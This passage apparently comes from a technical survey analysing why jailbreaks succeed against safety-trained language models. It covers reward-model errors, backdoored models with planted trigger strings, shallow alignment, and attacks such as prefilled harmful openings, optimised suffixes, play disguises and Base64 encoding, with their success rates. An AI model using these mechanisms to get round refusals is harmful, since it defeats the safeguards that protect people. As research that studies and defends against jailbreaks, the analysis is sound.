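| GRM, 8B | 89% | 55% | 58% | 39% | 55% |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 91% | 95% | 90% | 87% | 90% |
| URM, 8B | 87% | 93% | 75% | 81% | 88% |
| QRM, 8B | 82% | 97% | 90% | 78% | 75% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 87% | 88% | 32% | 47% | 86% |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 93% | 86% | 79% | 85% | 86% |
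| Skywork-Critic, 8B | 91% | 96% | 96% | 90% | 94% |
| Skywork-Critic, 70B | 92% | 98% | 89% | 89% | 95% |
| Self-taught evaluator, 70B | 91% | 67% | 8% | 12% | 61% |

Seven of the ten models ranked the refusal first at least 75% of the time under every template. Their average accuracy was 90% on direct requests and 89% under the templates. The other three averaged 89% on direct requests but only 51% under the templates.

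The three failures are the kind of error that the reward explanation requires, and tests on direct requests would not have predicted them. Self-taught evaluator and the smaller Skywork-Reward model were both 91% accurate on direct requests, but under template 2 the first was 8% accurate and the second 90%. The two GRM models also had similar accuracy on direct requests, and only the larger one failed under the templates. This fits the argument that accuracy on familiar data is a poor predictor of accuracy elsewhere.

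But most of the reward models did not make this error, so reward learning does not inevitably produce it. If a developer had trained a policy with one of the seven and a template still jailbroke it, the reward model would probably have ranked the refusal correctly.

The seven good results may be somewhat inflated. Wu and colleagues left out the harmless requests that an assistant should answer, so a reward model that always ranked refusals first would have scored 100%. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, accuracy was higher under the template than on the direct request, perhaps because the templates mentioned immoral and illegal content, which made the harmful intent easier to recognise. An attacker might use a subtler disguise. The templates were also already public, so developers may have included them in their training data.

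The harmful answers were also written for the direct request. A jailbroken assistant would usually answer in the voice of the character, and a reward model might score that answer higher for following the instruction to play the character. A better test would score the answers that a jailbroken assistant actually gives.

The worst result, from Self-taught evaluator, may have another explanation. This judge is a language model that reads the prompt before it names the better response, so the template may have jailbroken it as it would a chatbot. The reward error would then be the result of a jailbreak, and we would still need to explain why that jailbreak worked. The two Skywork-Critic models judge responses in the same way and did well, so not all judges of this type have this weakness.

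If jailbreaks transfer between models because their reward models share errors, the same template should mislead most reward models. Template 3 lowered the accuracy of all ten reward models, but by 8 points or less for seven of them. Four templates are too few to rule out shared errors on other disguises.

### A gap computed from the policy

Chatbot developers rarely release the reward models they trained with. In *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to do without them by using the implicit reward, which requires only the trained policy and a reference policy. They argued that errors in the reward are the main reason aligned models are vulnerable to attack.

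For a prompt $x$, a harmless response $y^+$ and a harmful response $y^-$, they define the gap as

$$\Delta(x) = \log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}.$$

The gap is positive if training multiplied the probability of the harmless response by a larger factor than that of the harmful one. For example, if training doubled the probability of a refusal and halved that of a harmful answer, the gap would be $\log 2 - \log 0.5 \approx 1.39$. Xie and colleagues treat a gap near or below zero as a sign that the reward was wrong.

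This interpretation comes from the formula for the optimal policy. If the policy is exactly optimal for a learned reward $\hat R$ with a KL penalty, the term that depends only on the prompt cancels, which leaves

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{\hat R(x,y^+) - \hat R(x,y^-)}{\beta}.$$

The gap then has the same sign as the difference between the reward model's two scores. If the policy isn't optimal on this prompt, the equation may not hold, and the two signs can differ.

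### The test on poisoned models

Xie and colleagues first tested the gap on models with a known fault. Other researchers had trained five versions of Llama 2 7B using RLHF with deliberately poisoned comparisons. Each version learned to respond harmfully whenever the prompt ended with a particular secret string, a planted trigger called a backdoor.

Xie and colleagues computed the gap with no string, with the strings planted in the other four models, and with the model's own string.

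| End of the prompt | Prompts with a negative gap |
|---|---|
| No string | about 20% |
| Another model's string | about 40% |
| The model's own string | nearly 99% |

The reward in this experiment was wrong, because the poisoned labels favoured harmful responses after the secret string. The gap detected the fault almost every time. But Xie and colleagues did not test models that respond harmfully for some other reason, so the experiment does not show that a negative gap means a reward error.

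How they chose the responses also made a high figure likely. They sampled the harmful response from the poisoned model with its secret string in the prompt, and the harmless response from the same model without the string. They then measured both responses on the prompt with the string. When a policy generates responses to a prompt, their average implicit reward is the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, which is never negative.

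The harmful responses therefore had an average implicit reward of zero or more on this prompt, whatever had caused the model to give them. The harmless responses came from a different prompt, so their average could have been negative. The gap would probably also have been negative if someone had planted the backdoor by training the model to imitate harmful examples, without a reward model.

Without a string, this effect favours the harmless response, because the model generated that response for the same prompt. Yet the gap was negative for about 20% of prompts. If those responses were harmless, as the design assumes, then the gap can be negative even when the model behaves well.

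Xie and colleagues later tested the gap on attacks against ordinary models. For Vicuna-13B, it scored 0.97 at separating successful from failed attacks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A measure based only on the probability of the harmful response scored 0.82. The gap is therefore useful for predicting a policy's behaviour. But it is computed from the policy's own probabilities on the attacked prompt, so it should be predictive whether or not a reward error is responsible.

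### Why the sign of the gap can mislead

Rearranging the definition shows how the gap relates to behaviour:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi(y^-|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)} + \Delta(x).$$

The left side is positive when the trained policy is more likely to give the harmless response. The first term on the right is the reference policy's preference between the two responses, and the gap is how much training changed that preference. A strong enough initial preference for compliance can outweigh a positive gap, as with the DPO model described earlier.

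This may have happened with Llama 2 7B Chat. Xie and colleagues found that its gap stayed positive on every test prompt, even under attack. Yet their attack succeeded on about 5 of the 104 test requests (4.8%) with one attempt and 11 (10.6%) with ten. They counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so some of these responses may not have been harmful. The rest would be jailbreaks in which training had moved the model in the right direction, but not far enough.

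Conversely, the gap can be negative even when the trained model is safe on almost every attempt. Suppose the reference policy refuses a prompt 99.9% of the time and the trained policy refuses it 99% of the time. If we treat refusal and compliance as single responses, the gap is about −2.3.

A negative gap can also occur when the reward model is right. Suppose someone disguises the email request as a scene in a play. The reference policy complies half the time, and the reward model scores the refusal 2 points higher than the compliant response. The developers never use this prompt in reinforcement learning, but they train the model to help with many harmless plays. The model becomes more willing to write whatever a scene requires, and it now complies with the disguised request 80% of the time. The gap is $\ln(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.39$. By Xie and colleagues' measure, the reward is wrong, although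 the reward model ranks the two responses correctly.

The choice of reference policy creates another problem. Xie and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as the reference for all their target models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is not derived from Llama 2. For that model, the log-ratio includes every difference between two separately trained language models, not just the effect of safety training. They also note that the definition applies to any model fine-tuned from the reference policy. That includes models trained only by imitation, which have no reward model that could be wrong.

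### A test with four outcomes

To find out whether a reward error caused a jailbreak, researchers need to know how the reward model used in training ranks responses to a disguised prompt and how the policy responds to that same prompt. Wu and colleagues measured reward models but not the policies trained on them, while Xie and colleagues measured only policies. Measuring both would give four possible outcomes.

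| | Policy refuses | Policy complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model ranks the refusal first** | Safety training worked on this disguise | The ranking is not at fault. The policy failed to learn it or to generalise, or the reward gap was too small |
| **Reward model ranks the harmful answer first** | The reward is wrong, but the policy did not learn the error | The outcome that the reward explanation predicts |

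Counting the prompts in each cell would show the maximum share of jailbreaks that reward errors could explain. Suppose a policy complies with 30% of disguised prompts and its reward model misranks 11% of them, the average for the seven better models under Wu and colleagues' templates. Even if the policy complied with every misranked prompt, misranking could explain only 11 of every 30 jailbreaks. In the other 19 (63%), the reward model would have ranked the refusal first. The three weaker models misranked about half the pairs, so for them reward errors could explain every jailbreak.

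The limit assumes the largest possible overlap between misranked prompts and jailbreaks. If the two were unrelated, they would still coincide on 3.3% of prompts (11% of 30%). If reward errors explain jailbreaks, the overlap should be larger. Researchers could test this by comparing how often the policy complies when the reward model is wrong and when it is right. If the rates were the same, there would be little reason to attribute jailbreaks to misranking.

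A larger overlap would still not prove that the reward error caused the jailbreaks. Developers often build the reward model and the policy from similar base models, so the same disguise might cause errors in both. Researchers would also need to check that the disguise appeared during reinforcement learning, when the reward model could affect the policy directly. To test causation, they could correct the reward on some of the misranked prompts, retrain the policy and see whether those jailbreaks stop working.

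The ranking also leaves out the size of the reward gap. Suppose the reference policy complies with a disguised prompt 90% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the true reward is 1 point higher for refusing than for complying. If the reward model scores refusing only 0.1 points higher, its ranking is right, but the optimal policy still complies 77% of the time. With the correct gap of 1 point, it would comply about once in 2,500 tries. An error in the size of the gap can therefore cause a jailbreak that is classified in the four-way table as the policy's fault.

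Researchers who know $\beta$ and have the reference policy can correct for this by using the formula to predict how often an optimal policy would comply, given the learned rewards, and comparing that with how often the trained policy complies. If the prediction is 77% and the policy complies about 77% of the time, the learned reward and the reference policy together explain the result. If the prediction is close to zero and the policy still complies, the cause must be how the policy learned or generalised.

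None of these studies ran the full test, but it would not require a frontier model. A research group that trains its own small model by RLHF already has the policy, reference policy and reward model that the test needs. For example, Liu and colleagues' model still gave harmful responses to disguised prompts after training against an attacker. They could score those responses with their training judge and count how many it wrongly rates as safe.

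## Would jailbreaks remain if the reward were correct?

A policy can comply with a disguised request even if the reward model scores every response as the developers intended. The KL penalty can leave a harmful answer quite likely on a prompt that the reference policy almost never refuses. Training can also teach a model to open with a refusal without teaching it to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. Both arguments assume a correct reward, so any jailbreaks they explain are not caused by errors in the reward model.

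### What the KL penalty leaves behind

Suppose the true reward is 1 for every refusal and 0 for every harmful answer, the reward model matches it exactly, and β is 0.1. By the formula for the optimal policy, training divides the odds of a harmful answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the reference policy refuses the email request half the time, the trained policy gives a harmful answer with probability 0.000045.

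Suppose someone disguises the request as a scene in a play, and the reference policy refuses this version only once in 10,000 tries. The same division gives a 31% chance of a harmful answer, even if the disguised prompt was in the training set and the optimiser was perfect.

| How often the reference policy refuses | Harmful answers after training, β = 0.1 | Harmful answers after training, β = 0.05 |
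|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.0045% | 0.0000002% |
| Once in 100 | 0.45% | 0.00002% |
| Once in 10,000 | 31% | 0.002% |
| Once in 1,000,000 | 98% | 0.2% |

If the optimal policy refused more often, its penalty would grow by more than its reward. A policy that always refused the disguised prompt would have a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference policy. Its reward would be 1 and its penalty 0.92, for a net of 0.08, whereas refusing 69% of the time nets 0.12. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyzes this trade-off in general, deriving the highest reward that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence when the reward is ideal. In its tests, which included safety data, best-of-$n$ sampling came close to this limit.

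Halving β almost eliminates the problem for this disguise, although a lower β also makes it easier for an overestimated reward to outweigh the penalty. Doubling the reward gap would reduce the problem just as much, and a gap of 1 is small, since 27% of labelers would still prefer the harmful answer. If 99.9% preferred the refusal, the gap would be 6.9. The trained policy would then comply half the time only on a prompt that the reference policy refused about once in $10^{30}$ tries. Residual probability therefore explains jailbreaks well only if reward gaps are small compared with β or attackers can find prompts that make the reference policy extremely unlikely to refuse.

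### Can an attacker move the model far enough?

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue in *Mission Impossible* that jailbreaks are unavoidable under reasonable assumptions. They split a prompt into a concept, such as breaking into a stranger's email account, and a query, the wording around it. They assume that the attacker can change only the query and that the concept alone determines which responses are possible. Changing the query therefore changes only how likely each response is.

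They also assume that safety training leaves harmful responses possible. The KL-penalised optimum does so because it never reduces a nonzero probability to zero. Su and colleagues attribute this to the penalty and propose giving the reference policy a safer version of each harmful prompt.

If a concept has $n$ possible responses, the model's behaviour on a prompt is a list of $n$ probabilities, which is a point in $n$-dimensional space. The harmful zone contains every point where harmful responses have a total probability of at least $p$. Su and colleagues say that $p$ should be very small, because an attacker needs only about $1/p$ attempts to get one harmful response. If $p$ is 0.01, the disguised prompt in the example is far inside the zone and the direct prompt is outside it.

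The attacker in their theorem is "ε-bounded", meaning that a change of query can move the point by a distance of up to $\epsilon$ toward the harmful zone. The attacker then finds a jailbreak with probability at least

$$1 - \gamma_s\big(1 - \Phi(a + \sqrt{n-1}\,\epsilon)\big), \qquad a \approx \frac{|E_h| - 1 - (n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}}.$$

Here $|E_h|$ is the number of harmful responses and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The probability in the theorem is taken over the models that training might produce, not over repeated attempts on one model.

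The proof bounds how much of the space is out of the attacker's reach. If training picked a point uniformly at random, that point would be out of reach with probability at most $1-\Phi(\cdot)$. Real training favours safe points, and $\gamma_s$ is the largest factor by which it makes any out-of-reach point more likely than a uniform choice would.

With 1,001 possible responses, 500 of them harmful, and $p = 0.01$, $a$ is around 155, so the term $1-\Phi(\cdot)$ is practically zero even if $\epsilon$ is zero. Nearly every model drawn uniformly at random would therefore fail without any attack, but such a model gives harmful responses about half the total probability, which is nothing like a model trained to refuse. If training always put the model out of the attacker's reach, $\gamma_s$ would be so large that the bound fell to zero or below, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

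Whether jailbreaks remain therefore depends on how large $\epsilon$ is for a model that already refuses direct prompts. In the example, an attacker has to raise the probability of harmful answers from 0.000045 to 0.01, a distance of about 0.01 if we measure how much probability moves from harmless to harmful answers. An attacker who can move only 0.005 will fail. Su and colleagues assume a value of $\epsilon$ rather than deriving one from how models respond to reworded prompts.

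Their experiments suggest that attackers can greatly raise the probability that small open models give harmful answers. They trained one model with ordinary DPO and tested it on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. It gave no harmful answers to the direct requests, but an attack that added an optimised suffix succeeded on 47% of them. The model always chose its most likely next token in these tests, so a harmful answer with a probability of 1% would not have appeared. The suffix must have made each token of the harmful answer the model's most likely choice.

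### Prompts as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a mechanism by which a prompt could move a model this far. They describe the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

A model with a small $\alpha$ rarely behaves badly on its own. But each sentence in a prompt is evidence about which component is producing the text, so a sentence that the ill-behaved component is more likely to write raises the probability that the model's next words come from that component. Suppose each such sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by about $e^d$, where $d$ measures how easy the components are to tell apart. After $m$ sentences, those odds have grown by a factor of about $e^{dm}$.

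Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt exists that brings the model's average behaviour to within $\delta$ of a fixed bad level, and that its length in sentences need be only

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\delta} + \log 4\right).$$

For $\alpha = 0.000045$, $d = 5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, three sentences from the attacker are enough. If training makes $\alpha$ a million times smaller, the attacker needs only three more. Under these assumptions, safety training protects against prompts of every length only if it removes the bad behaviour entirely.

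The result still holds when a correct reward selects the response. In one version of the theorem, developers use best-of-$n$ sampling with the true behaviour score, and a jailbreak prompt needs only $(\log n)/d$ more sentences, or about 1.4 for 1,000 samples at $d = 5$. The same reasoning weakens the objection that real reward gaps are large. If each sentence moved the reference policy's log-odds by 5 nats, 14 sentences would cancel a reward gap of 6.9 at β = 0.1.

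To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. They then prompted the original chat model with sentences sampled from the copy. The chat model's behaviour turned negative after about three sentences, close to what their fitted values predicted. They estimated that $d$ was about five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained one, and therefore conjectured that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

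The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that the ill-behaved component stays ill-behaved after any prompt and that the two components remain distinguishable as the prompt gets longer. A model that refuses more firmly as a prompt becomes more hostile may have no such component. The tests also covered traits such as disagreeableness rather than instructions for crimes, and their prompts openly displayed the bad behaviour. Most jailbreaks hide it, so the theory explains prompts full of bad examples better than it explains requests disguised as a translation or a play.

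### Trying many times

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, models what happens when an attacker tries repeatedly. The attacker makes many slightly altered versions of a request and samples one or more responses to each. The chance that a response is harmful is

$$p = e^{-(u + v/T)},$$

capped at 1, where $T$ is the sampling temperature. The baseline barrier $u$ depends on the request, and the extra barrier $v$ also varies at random from one altered version to the next. Biroli assumes that $u$ follows a normal distribution across requests and $v$ an exponential distribution for each request. Five numbers then describe a model's vulnerability for any number of versions and responses.

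Biroli fitted the model to open language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, altering the requests mostly by adding noise to the vectors that represent the input. Fits to at most 100 versions of each request predicted the results for 10,000 versions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the combined barrier averaged 4.40 with a standard deviation of 1.76. A request with the average barrier yields a harmful answer 1.2% of the time, so 100 attempts succeed at least once about 71% of the time. For a request one standard deviation harder, the figures are 0.2% and 19%.

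Biroli disputes earlier findings that the attack's failure rate falls as a power of the number of attempts, and sometimes eventually exponentially. In this model, the exponent keeps drifting as attempts accumulate. The exponential phase is consistent with a small test set, because after enough attempts only the hardest request is left, and the failure rate for any single request falls exponentially.

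We can't tell from the spread in vulnerability what caused it, as with Nguyen and colleagues' repeated requests. A standard deviation of 1.76 could come from a reference policy whose odds of complying typically vary by a factor of about 6 between requests. At β = 0.1, it could also come from correct reward gaps that vary by 0.18.

### Safety training that reaches only the first few tokens

The residual-probability argument assumes that training reaches its optimum. Real training stops short of it and seems to change some parts of a response much more than others. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. Using harmful answers to 330 requests, they measured the KL divergence between each pair's next-token predictions at every position in the answer.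 The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, a pattern they call shallow alignment.

Changing the first few tokens of a response is enough to make a model look safe. The base Llama model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 69% of the requests. Starting each response with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate to 2%. A base model's training text includes many refusals, so the model can predict how they usually continue.

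The weakness appears when a response doesn't start with a refusal. Llama 2 7B Chat gave no harmful responses to the plain requests, but when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave harmful responses 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57%. Someone who can't write the opening of the response can try to elicit it through the prompt. People searching for adversarial suffixes often try only to make an agreeable opening more likely, because the model tends to continue from there much as its base model would.

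Qi and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to what the model sees in training. People who write example responses don't start with instructions for a crime and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward model scores responses that the policy generates, and a policy that has learned to open with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening. If one response in 10,000 has such an opening, a run with 100,000 responses to harmful requests contains about ten. Even if the reward model scores all ten correctly, they will have little effect on the policy.

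This evidence comes from a few models, most of them small. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that research on shallow alignment does not establish that safety as a whole is just a filter added to an unchanged model.

### A gradient for each token

Young (2026) argues in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that a correct reward makes shallow alignment inevitable under the standard objective. In this argument, a function gives every complete response $y$ a harm score between 0 and 1. Training minimises expected harm plus a KL penalty, which is the RLHF objective with negative harm as the reward.

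Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of a response given its first $t$ tokens, if the policy writes the rest. Suppose a policy opens its response to the email request with "Sorry" or "Sure" with equal probability. A response that opens with "Sorry" is always harmless. After "Sure", the policy gives a working method 90% of the time and a useless one otherwise. The remaining tokens only fill in the details.

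Before the first token, $h_0$ is 0.45. It becomes 0 after "Sorry" and 0.9 after "Sure", which average to 0.45. After "Sure", it becomes 1 or 0 once the policy picks a method, and the probability-weighted average of these values is 0.9. A sequence like this, whose expected next value always equals its current value, is called a martingale.

The martingale property lets Young assign each part of the training gradient to one token. The standard formula for the gradient of expected harm is $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y)]$. The harm score equals $h_0$ plus the changes in $h$ at each token, and $\log P_\theta(y)$ is a sum of one term per token. When we multiply the two sums, a change in $h$ at one token and the gradient term of a different token average to zero. Only the matching pairs remain:

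$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The covariance measures how strongly the choice of token $t$ affects expected harm. If every possible token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero, and training to reduce harm provides no signal for changing that choice. Young uses the term harm horizon for the point after which the response's harm score can no longer change, and proves that tokens beyond it contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm.

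For the email request, we can calculate how fast expected harm changes with the log-odds of each choice.

| Probability of opening with "Sure" | Gradient at the opening | Gradient at the choice of method | Gradient at later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0089 | 0.0009 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.000009 | 0 |

At the start of training, the gradient on the opening is five times as large as the gradient on the choice of method. Both gradients shrink as the policy learns to open with "Sorry", and it can almost stop learning while still giving a working method nearly 90% of the time after "Sure". An attacker who gets the model to say "Sure" will then usually get the method too. The rows of the table show the effect that Qi and colleagues describe, in which a harmful opening becomes too rare to train on. The last column shows the effect that Young describes,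 in which nothing remains to be decided.

### When is harm really settled?

Young concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal solution when harm has a short horizon, and that better optimisation or more data can't make it deeper. That conclusion depends on whether the opening of a response determines how harmful it will be. Once a response has given a working method, later tokens can't make it harmless. But after "Sure, here's", the model can still refuse or give something harmless.

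In that case, the optimal policy is not shallow. If we apply the formula for the optimal policy to the rest of a response after an opening $o$, it gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{harmful} \mid x, o)}{\pi^*(\text{safe} \mid x, o)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{harmful} \mid x, o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{safe} \mid x, o)}\; e^{-1/\beta}$$

when safe responses have a reward of 1 and harmful ones 0. Suppose the reference policy goes on to give harmful instructions 90% of the time after "Sure, here's". At β = 0.1, the optimal policy does so 0.04% of the time, however rarely it uses this opening. A model that can't recover from a few agreeable words has therefore not reached the optimum.

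This doesn't contradict Young's theorems, which average over the openings that the policy uses. An opening with a probability of one in 10,000 hardly affects that average, but an attacker can choose it every time. For such openings, the better explanation for shallow alignment is that they rarely occur in training, as Qi and colleagues suggest.

Their results with supplied openings are consistent with this, since the chat model still avoided a harmful response 43% of the time after 40 tokens of a harmful answer. Each response may still have been able to turn out harmful or harmless at that point. However, the figure is an average over 330 requests, and the model may instead have been certain to comply with some and certain to refuse others. In that case, the prompt and the opening together had already determined whether the response would be harmful.

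Young acknowledges further limits. The theory treats the harm score as known and the prompt as fixed, so a model could be deeply aligned on its training prompts but shallowly aligned on new ones. The theory also measures harm token by token, although harm depends on meaning.

The covariance formula also does not cover DPO. It applies to responses that the policy generates during training, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of responses that can include full harmful answers. Every token of those answers contributes to the DPO loss, whether or not the policy would now write it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much standard DPO and a method that trains in stages each suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 under standard DPO and 9.0 under the staged method. The training method can therefore greatly affect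 the depth of alignment, which is hard to reconcile with a limit that applies regardless of optimisation quality.

### Tokens the model can already predict

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) offers an explanation that covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO and doesn't mention reward. Language models tend to continue a text the way it began, which the paper calls autoregressive consistency. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict most of the rest, so it learns little from training on those later tokens.

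In supervised fine-tuning, a token with probability $p$ adds $-\log p$ to the loss, and the gradient on that token's own score has size $1-p$. The gradient is therefore 0.99 for a first token with probability 0.01, but only 0.01 for a later token with probability 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove that if every later token has a probability near 1, and some other quantities stay bounded, training with small enough steps keeps the predictions for those later tokens close to the base model's.

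Measurements by Lyu and colleagues support a weaker version of this assumption. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that two Llama base models assigned to each next token. The probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off. They argue that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, which can continue in many equivalent ways. But at 0.5 the gradient is still half its maximum, and a response has many more late tokens than early ones. Predictability therefore probably reduces learning at later tokens but doesn't stop it.

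The theory also implies that a model's response could become harmful partway through. To test this, Lyu and colleagues inserted part of a harmful answer into a refusal and let the model continue. With 25 inserted tokens, a Llama 2 7B Chat model with extra training on ordinary refusals gave harmful responses 77% of the time, compared with 75% when the same number of harmful tokens came at the start. The refusal before the insertion therefore gave essentially no protection. The attack requires editing the model's response, which anyone running an open model can do but few users of a hosted chatbot can.

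In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also attribute shallow alignment to weak gradients at later tokens. They argue that training changes early tokens more because those tokens influence every later prediction. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found the KL divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at early tokens to about 0.5 at later ones.

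It is unclear what the remaining 0.5 does. Young points out that all tokens share the same network weights, so training on the opening also changes later predictions. Under the theory, these incidental changes beyond the harm horizon are unrelated to harm and should not help the model recover. But Bach and colleagues made a safety-trained model much safer by amplifying the difference between it and the base model. At each step, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the safety-trained model did. The success rate of attacks that supplied the first four tokens of a response fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of general ability. Some of the difference between the models after a harmful opening must therefore be relevant to safety. The harm horizon may lie beyond four tokens, though, so this does not directly test Young's claim.

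### Models that reason before they answer

Most of these experiments used models that answer immediately. A model that reasons first can decide whether to help much later in its output, in which case training should have its largest effect at that point. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before replying. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Young's theory predicts this pattern when the harm horizon is at the decision instead of the first few words. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the safety of the reply changed to match.

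*SAVeR²* (2026) trained reasoning models for safety using rewards that a program can verify. On safety data, the models' divergence from the base model instead stayed high throughout the reasoning and the final answer, so training with rewards doesn't always produce shallow alignment. Neither result shows how often current frontier models have shallow alignment, because their developers don't publish the base models needed for the comparison.

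### How reward errors could still contribute

Jailbreaks can happen without reward error, but these arguments don't rule out that reward error causes some of them. Even with a correct reward, the KL penalty leaves some probability of a harmful answer. A reward model that ranks refusal first but underestimates how much better it is than a harmful answer, for instance, increases that probability.

A reward error could also make alignment shallower. Young notes that a learned reward may have a harm horizon of its own, as an artefact of its training data. Suppose nearly every safe response in the comparisons begins with an apology and no harmful one does. The reward model can then predict the labelers' choices almost perfectly from the first few words, so it may learn to ignore the rest. It would give a high score to a response that apologises and then explains how to break into the email account.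 The true harm of that response depends on its later tokens, but training would get no signal from them.

Researchers could check for this error with responses like those Lyu and colleagues built, which begin as refusals and turn harmful partway through. If a reward model scores them almost as high as complete refusals, reward error is contributing to shallow alignment. If it scores them as low as ordinary harmful answers, the problem comes from which responses the policy generated during training or how it learned from them.

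## What do the model's generalisation and internal representations explain?

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why disguised requests can get past a model's refusals. One is competing objectives, where the request makes safety conflict with another goal that developers trained the model to pursue. The other is mismatched generalisation, where safety training did not cover such requests. Competing objectives may or may not involve a reward error, while mismatched generalisation can occur even if the reward is right on every prompt.

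### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt on which these goals conflict. Wei and colleagues told the model to open with an agreeable phrase in one attack, and ruled out the usual wording of a refusal in another. They tried both on 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. GPT-4 answered 3% of the direct requests, 22% with the agreeable opening and 25% with the ban on refusal wording. The content of the instructions mattered, not just the extra text, because the rate was 6% when they replaced the agreeable phrase with a plain greeting and zero when they reversed the rules about wording.

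A correct reward can produce this kind of jailbreak. Suppose someone claims to be a security consultant and asks how attackers break into email accounts. An answer is worth 1 point if the sender is honest and −20 if the sender is a criminal, and a refusal is worth 0. If 1% of the people who send this prompt are criminals, answering is worth 0.79 on average, so the correct reward favours answering everyone who sends it, including the criminals.

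A reward model can also give the two goals the wrong relative weights. In this example, answering is right only if fewer than 1 in 21 senders are criminals. A reward model that scored the harm at −2 instead of −20 would favour answering whenever fewer than 1 in 3 were criminals.

Wei and colleagues mainly attribute jailbreaks to the training objective. InstructGPT's objective included a KL penalty and a term for predicting the original training text, so training traded safety against both. In ordinary text, refusals rarely follow an agreeable opening, so after such an opening both terms favour continuing with the answer. In this explanation, the reward is correct but competes with the rest of the objective.

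### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training. A model can learn to read an unusual encoding during pretraining and then follow harmful instructions written in it, without having learned to refuse them. Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. With both request and reply in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, largely because it couldn't read the encoding. A more capable model can therefore have weaknesses that a less capable one lacks, and Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone won't remove them.

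When only the request was encoded and the reply was in plain English, the rates fell to 9% for GPT-4 and zero for Claude. Encoding the reply may have helped the attack because the model could no longer open with a familiar refusal, which would connect this attack to shallow alignment.

A reward model is usually a language model with limited training data of its own, so it can fail to generalise in the same way. That failure directly affects the policy only once developers include encoded prompts in reinforcement learning.

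*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* predicts that techniques a model resists separately can succeed together, because the combination lies further from anything in safety training. Wei and colleagues' results for Claude v1.3 fit this prediction. Used alone, the agreeable opening, the ban on refusal wording and the encoding succeeded on 0, 5 and 12 of the 32 requests. The three together succeeded on 21, so at least 4 of those requests had resisted each technique alone. But this combination exploits competing objectives as well as mismatched generalisation, so the result doesn't favour one explanation over the other.

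Wei and colleagues could not inspect these models' weights or training data, and they describe their evidence as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the specific reasons for these failures insufficiently understood. Researchers can study open models more closely because they can measure and change what happens inside them.

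### A direction for refusal

At each token, a language model represents the text so far as a vector of several thousand numbers, which each layer updates. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in these vectors. They averaged the vectors for harmful instructions, averaged those for harmless ones, and took the difference:

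$$r = \text{mean}(v_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(v_{\text{harmless}}).$$

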